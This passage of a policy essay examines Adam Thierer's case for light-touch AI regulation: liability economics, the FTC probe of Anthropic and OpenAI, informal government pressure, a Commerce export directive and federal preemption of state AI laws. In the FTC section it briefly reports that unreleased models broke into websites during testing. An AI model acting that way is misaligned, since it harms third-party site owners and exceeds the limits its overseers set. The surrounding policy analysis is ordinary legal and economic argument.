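The DMV could act quickly because Waymo needs its permission to operate. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the agency added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. California's ex ante rules have long required companies to obtain permits before testing or deploying driverless cars, and to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages. The state had also used its permit power in October 2023, when it suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxi business the following year.

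Thierer limits his description to the rules "at the federal level", and it is accurate there. But states also regulate driverless cars, and a company deciding whether to launch in San Francisco has to consider California's licensing rules. The record therefore can't show that guidance and recalls are enough by themselves. It also gives little support to aircraft-style certification, because Waymo has covered millions of miles under California's permits, which are far less demanding. Arizona requires much less than California, so comparing Waymo's safety in the two states would test Thierer's position better than the national average does. Texas, long one of the most permissive states, passed a law in 2025 requiring driverless operators to get state authorisation.

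### When liability works

Economists have a standard way of deciding how much to leave to lawsuits. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations:

1. Whether companies or regulators know more about the risk.
2. Whether the company could pay for the harm in full.
3. Whether victims would actually sue.
4. How much each system costs to run.

Companies usually know more about their products than regulators do, which favours liability over prior approval. Waymo understands its software better than an official does, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge. This argument is weaker for frontier models, because their developers often discover a capability only after training. Approval regimes can also produce knowledge. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA's process makes drug companies document their reasoning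 as they go and builds expertise inside the agency.

Liability also tends to cost less to administer, since courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while a licensing agency must examine every product. How likely victims are to sue varies more from case to case. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car knows what caused the injury, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that a program made the decision. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients may be unable to find out which model it was.

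Shavell concluded that liability is appropriate for ordinary accidents, but that activities posing major hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), found that using both is generally best, because regulators lack information and the incentives lawsuits create are too weak. By these criteria, driverless cars are good candidates for Thierer's approach, and hiring software is a doubtful one. For catastrophic risk, the problem is the second criterion.

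### Harms larger than the company

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion faces a 1 percent risk of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is only 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million. A $300 million precaution that removes the risk would leave society $700 million better off, but a firm that considered only its own liability would skip it.

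Now suppose the possible harm is $5 billion. The firm could pay in full, so its expected payment equals the expected harm of $50 million. It would rightly buy any precaution costing less than that and reject one costing $300 million. Liability works well here without anyone in government having to estimate the risk.

Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the whole judgment "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Real executives also care about their reputations and about not hurting people, so the example overstates the danger somewhat. A developer worth several hundred billion dollars could in principle pay for a $100 billion disaster, although its value might collapse afterwards, but no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions. Smaller developers are more likely to be judgment proof, which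 complicates the case for exempting them from regulation.

### Weil's proposals and Thierer's possible replies

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to reform liability law to handle such cases. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes strict liability for especially dangerous AI development, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness, and mandatory liability insurance for developers. He would also let courts award punitive damages for a smaller accident when it shows that the developer had risked a catastrophe too large to pay for, even without malice.

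Suppose the flaw in the example above also has a separate 10 percent chance of causing a small accident, and the $300 million precaution would prevent both. Punitive damages of $3 billion in the small case would add $300 million to the firm's expected payments, for a total of $400 million, and the precaution would be worth buying. But if the small accident is as unlikely as the catastrophe, at 1 percent, even taking the firm's entire $10 billion would add only $100 million, for a total of $200 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Weil's method therefore depends on catastrophes having fairly common warning accidents.

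It would also need changes in the law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. A $3 billion award would therefore normally require an accident that did more than $300 million of damage.

Thierer could answer that insurance will largely solve this problem without new legal doctrines. He expects the market for algorithmic insurance to grow as lawsuits multiply, and insurers already push their customers to improve cybersecurity. But the $10 billion firm has little reason to insure against the full $100 billion, because it would pay a fair premium of about $1 billion mostly to cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. In a later article, Shavell examined rules that require companies to hold minimum assets or insurance, which can restore the incentive. Such a rule is ex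 ante regulation, since a developer without cover could not operate. Thierer might still prefer it to a licensing agency because private insurers would judge the risk, but they have almost no past AI catastrophes on which to base a price.

His other likely reply is that America already has too many lawsuits. In the 2023 study, Thierer assumes that common-law liability will apply to AI and asks whether it will "impose too great a burden". Weil's punitive damages would add to that burden and make awards harder to predict. The objection is reasonable, but if Thierer is right that courts are a costly and erratic backstop, he has a reason to accept some safety rules set in advance. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of litigation discourages innovation, and that such rules can therefore encourage it.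 A company that met the standard would have some protection from suits.

### The FTC investigates Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now testing how far existing powers extend to frontier AI. News of its investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic came one day after the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency had begun the probe that summer. In mid-October it sent both companies subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for records of security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children,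 about the safety of its chatbot.

Without any new statute, the FTC can compare what the companies told the public about safety with what their own records show, which no outside researcher can do. That is impressive reach for laws that don't mention AI, and it could mean that companies face consequences for breaking even voluntary promises.

The FTC's authority fits some of the incidents badly, however. Several involved unreleased models that broke into websites during testing. These models had no customers to deceive, and the websites' owners had bought nothing from the developers. The FTC could argue that the companies misrepresented their safeguards or that lax testing was an unfair practice, but nobody can be sure which theory it will choose or whether a court would agree.

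Companies have little guidance on what the FTC expects. Thierer quotes a 2023 blog post in which an FTC lawyer warned businesses against baseless claims about AI. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, has since criticised the agency for deleting some of its AI guidance and creating uncertainty for the companies it regulates.

On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its IPO to investors. The agency said people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name them. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that Anthropic had told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny and warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. A design change the FTC obtained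 in a settlement would bind Anthropic much as a regulation would, but without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule.

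## Informal coercion, state laws and the role left for Congress

A company that settles with the FTC receives a written order that other companies can read. Officials can also change what a company does with a phone call, a speech or a pointed question, and leave no public record. This informal government pressure, backed by an implied threat rather than a formal order, is called *jawboning*. It is an awkward subject for Thierer because it can look the same from the outside as the voluntary cooperation he recommends.

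### Regulation by raised eyebrow

Thierer himself describes the practice in his 2020 article. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could fine a broadcaster for indecent programmes or revoke its licence, but the courts gradually cut back those powers on free-speech grounds. The agency turned to letters of inquiry, in which it asked a station to explain what it had aired. It didn't order any changes, but stations often changed their programming because the FCC decided whether they kept their licences. People in the industry called this "regulation by raised eyebrow". The FCC hardly ever revoked a licence and rarely needed to, since revocation was "the equivalent of a regulatory death penalty". The agency also extracted concessions from companies that needed its approval for a merger.

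Other agencies get similar results more quietly. The FDA labels its guidance on medical device cybersecurity "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations," but Thierer observes that companies tend to follow such guidance to avoid unwanted attention. He adds that older agencies with broad powers expect more obedience to their "voluntary" advice than newer ones do.

These examples suggest a test with two parts: whether a company can refuse without penalty, and whether it can see the rule and appeal against it. NIST's risk framework passes easily, since anyone can read it and nobody punishes a company for ignoring it. The FCC's letters failed both parts. A station that quietly dropped a programme had no order to challenge, so no judge reviewed the FCC's reasons. Ordinary regulation is meant to penalise refusal, so it fails the first part, but it can pass the second. It leaves companies less free than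 real soft law does, but it is more accountable than jawboning.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But a company has to prove that it was threatened, and it may not want to sue an agency whose goodwill it will need later.

### The order, the directive and the phone call

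On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Duque (2026), in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*, describes it as narrower than many in Washington had expected. According to The Blaze, the Treasury and the National Security Agency run a classified benchmarking process to decide when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then voluntarily submit it, and the government gets 30 days to work with the model before anyone else outside the company does. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute to support it. Formally, a developer could therefore refuse to submit a model, but it could not read the whole rule because the benchmarks were secret.

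Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power. Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a special licence to distribute its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, abroad or to share them with anyone who was not a US citizen, including its own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models off for every customer.

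Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the directive's likely legal authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but it had never used one so broadly, and it published neither the directive nor its reasons. Anthropic said that the government was worried about reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, reports that the models returned on July 1.

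The directive was a binding order under an existing statute, not soft law, so its failure on the first part of the test is unsurprising. It did badly on the second part because other developers could not see what had triggered it and because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. That exemption would have left Anthropic with only an appeal inside the department or a constitutional claim.

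OpenAI's experience two weeks later was closer to the broadcasters'. On June 26 the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). No public order required this. But OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's best products off the market, and an example like that can make companies more willing to comply with informal requests. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

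The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only", and Conner wrote in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. In November, The Information reported in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" that this had not changed.

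Some of the secrecy is defensible. Publishing a benchmark for hacking ability would help developers train their models to pass it, and might teach attackers something too. That justifies hiding the test questions, but not who must take the test, how long it lasts or where to complain about the result. It is harder to judge whether a developer could really refuse, because no major developer is known to have tried, and after June few would want to be the first. The same doubt applies to the September 2026 accord, which the companies signed three months later.

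### A request for hard law

Thierer and Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, responded to the directive that Sunday in a Substack post, *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (Chilson and Thierer, 2026; R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*). They had little sympathy for Anthropic, which they accused of spreading panic about its own products, but they thought the directive "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem". They argued that every model has flaws that need patching, so companies will delay releases if officials can withdraw a model without explanation. They also feared that the episode would set a precedent for formal licensing, which a White House official had recently floated as an "FDA for AI".

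As a remedy, they ask Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards and transparent procedures, under civilian control. The request is notable from an advocate of soft law, though Thierer had made essentially the same complaint about executive discretion under President Biden. In 2024 he told a House subcommittee that Biden's AI order made policy by "executive fiat" and stretched the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law meant to encourage production, into a means of restricting it.

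The episode also complicates Thierer's case for relying on old statutes to cover new technology. Just Security suggests that Commerce may have no option except one-off private directives unless the government considers a broader set of safety rules. If so, the absence of an AI statute left officials to intervene in AI with a tool built for other purposes. The export-control law was the kind of old statute Thierer relies on, and the flexibility that helps the FTC catch a false advertisement also lets Commerce recall a chatbot.

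Supporters of licensing can therefore argue that a law with published criteria, a deadline for decisions, written reasons and a right of appeal would protect developers better than the discretion they face now. Thierer could reply that licensing would add delay and favour large companies with large legal departments. He could also say that a president with a licensing law would still have export controls, unless Congress restricted their use at the same time. That seems right, and it applies equally to his own framework. The post does not settle whether officials should ever be able to stop a release in advance, and he and the supporters of licensing probably still disagree about that. But both now want Congress to write the rules down.

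### From a "learning period" to preemption

A second tension is between Thierer's praise for decentralised, experimental governance and his support for a national policy. He wants Congress to stop the states from experimenting with much of AI law through *preemption*, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. This is one of the most centralising measures Congress has.

In his 2024 testimony, Thierer asked Congress to preempt state and local laws that create "a confusing patchwork of conflicting mandates", while conceding that Congress could not displace them all. He expected preemption to be easier for driverless cars and drones than for insurance, policing or education. By May 2024 he was also recommending a "learning period moratorium", a temporary halt to new AI rules while lawmakers studied the technology.

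The House put a version of this into its large budget bill in 2025. The provision would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years, and Frazier and Thierer (2025) answered the public's questions about it in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* recounts how senators renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted laws that apply to everyone and tied it to federal broadband money. On June 30 Thierer called a late compromise "a path forward". The next day the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the provision from the bill.

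His fullest plan came that September. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, divided the subject by type of rule:

- **Frontier models.** Congress would preempt state regulation of the most advanced models and their developers. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee safety and security, with more money and legal authority if Congress chose to provide them.
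- **Discrimination.** States could not require audits or impact assessments before an AI system was in use. They could still punish harmful uses under their general laws.
- **Everything else.** A standing federal working group would try to agree common definitions and standards with the states, for instance on child safety.

States would still decide how their own police, schools and election offices use AI. Hiring software would also remain subject to a state's discrimination law, but the state could not require the vendor to test it for bias before selling it.

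Since then the White House has moved faster than Congress. An executive order of December 11, 2025 told advisers to seek legislation preempting state AI laws and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Thierer had suggested in September that the department might investigate state rules that burden interstate commerce, so the order was close to what he wanted, although he distrusts the executive route. In January 2026 he signed Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026). The White House sent Congress formal recommendations in March that included preemption, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House proposal that June. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

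Thierer's support for preemption had limits. When reports suggested that the White House might accept a package of online safety bills in exchange for preemption, he and Josh Withrow called the trade a bad deal in R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026). After the November elections gave Democrats control of both houses, he predicted in R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that Congress would produce investigations and subpoenas rather than a comprehensive law, and that the patchwork of state laws would grow. Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy", from the same month, judged strong federal legislation much more likely than before, though any bill would need the president's signature.

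### Colorado, and whose experiment counts

Thierer's main example of a bad state law is Colorado's. The 2024 act required developers and users of "high-risk" AI, including hiring programs, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required many users to carry out impact assessments. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed it, warned that it would "create a complex compliance regime" and later endorsed a federal moratorium. Legislators postponed the act. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that the state agreed that same day to pause enforcement and that the court blocked the act three days later. By June, state lawmakers had advanced a narrower replacement.

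Colorado's act shows that a state can pass a law its own governor regrets, but it is weaker evidence for preemption. The state never enforced the act, so nobody knows what it would have cost or prevented. Colorado was also already correcting its mistake before any federal preemption law existed, which resembles the "muddling through" Thierer admires. He could answer that companies spent two years preparing for a rule that was never enforced, and that Colorado revised it with a federal lawsuit pending.

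His general argument concerns large states more than small ones. He counts more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country in 2025. In R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, Lukianoff and Thierer put the year's total at more than 1,200 introduced and 145 enacted, only about one in eight, and grant that many are narrow. His stronger point is that a developer can't easily build one model for California and another for Texas. If it follows the strictest state's rules everywhere, Texas loses the chance to try something looser. He argues that the usual defence of the states as laboratories then fails, because one state is in effect setting the rules for all of them.

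This argument is persuasive for frontier models, which developers train once and sell everywhere. It is much less persuasive for hiring software, because an employer can run a bias test for its Denver office and skip it in Dallas. Researchers could then compare states to see whether the test does any good. They have already learned something about vague scope and weak enforcement from New York City's audit rule, and a national ban on such rules would end that kind of learning.

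Critics also object to what would follow preemption. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* replies to an article by Frazier and Thierer, granting it "elements of truth" but accusing it of exaggerating the downsides of regulation and minimising those of having none. LawAI concludes that the 2025 moratorium would have virtually eliminated state rules aimed at AI. General laws on fraud, injury and discrimination would have survived, leaving the widest gap for risks those laws handle poorly, such as a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

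Thierer cites aviation, railways and food and drug safety as fields where Congress has preempted the states. But in each field, a federal agency sets binding safety rules, some of which require advance approval. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, also on his list, is a closer precedent for his proposal. It barred states from taxing internet access and put no federal tax in its place. Congress first set the ban for three years, then repeatedly extended it and finally made it permanent. An unregulated frontier model, however, might do much more harm than untaxed internet access did.

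Thierer's own premise about gridlock makes the gap harder to dismiss. If Congress can seldom pass technology laws, it may preempt state laws and then never pass the federal rules, or be unable to fix a preemption clause that turns out badly. An expiry date helps with the second problem because the states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. A three-year limit therefore fits Thierer's case for small, reversible steps better than permanent preemption does.

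### What Congress should and should not do

Besides preemption, Thierer wants Congress to review how agencies already regulate AI, give some of them more training or money, and subject their rules to strict cost-benefit analysis. In the 2025 testimony, he allows that "light-touch" federal rules "could include new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules". California's SB 53 is largely a transparency law, so part of his objection to it must be that a state passed it rather than Congress.

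In 2024, Thierer recommended that Congress preserve Section 230, the law that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, and ideally extend it to generative AI. That extension would weaken the liability he relies on as a backstop, because it could block some of the claims that injured people might otherwise bring against a chatbot's maker.

Thierer rejects a general AI regulator, licensing and any pause in development. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, contains most of what he opposes. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a new federal body has rules and a process for reviewing models. Its aim, according to Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, is to stop companies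 from "building machines humans cannot control".

Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman answered on September 28 in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They object to prison sentences of up to 20 years, a pause with no fixed end and a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. They also see a contradiction in Sanders's wish to restrict AI while funding public programmes from its profits. That objection is weak, since governments tax many things they also restrict. The bill's definition of superintelligence is easier to criticise. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, and a determined regulator might apply it to models already on sale.

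Thierer could oppose this bill and still support some ex ante rules. His 2022 criteria allow precaution against catastrophic and existential risks, but in 2024 he complained that too much AI debate dwelt on worst cases from "the dystopian plots of science fiction stories". In the 2025 testimony and the June 2026 post, he did not specify a particular danger, such as a model that can help design a biological weapon, or a level of evidence at which he would let the government hold a model back. He also has not said which AI risk, if any, already justifies ex ante rules.
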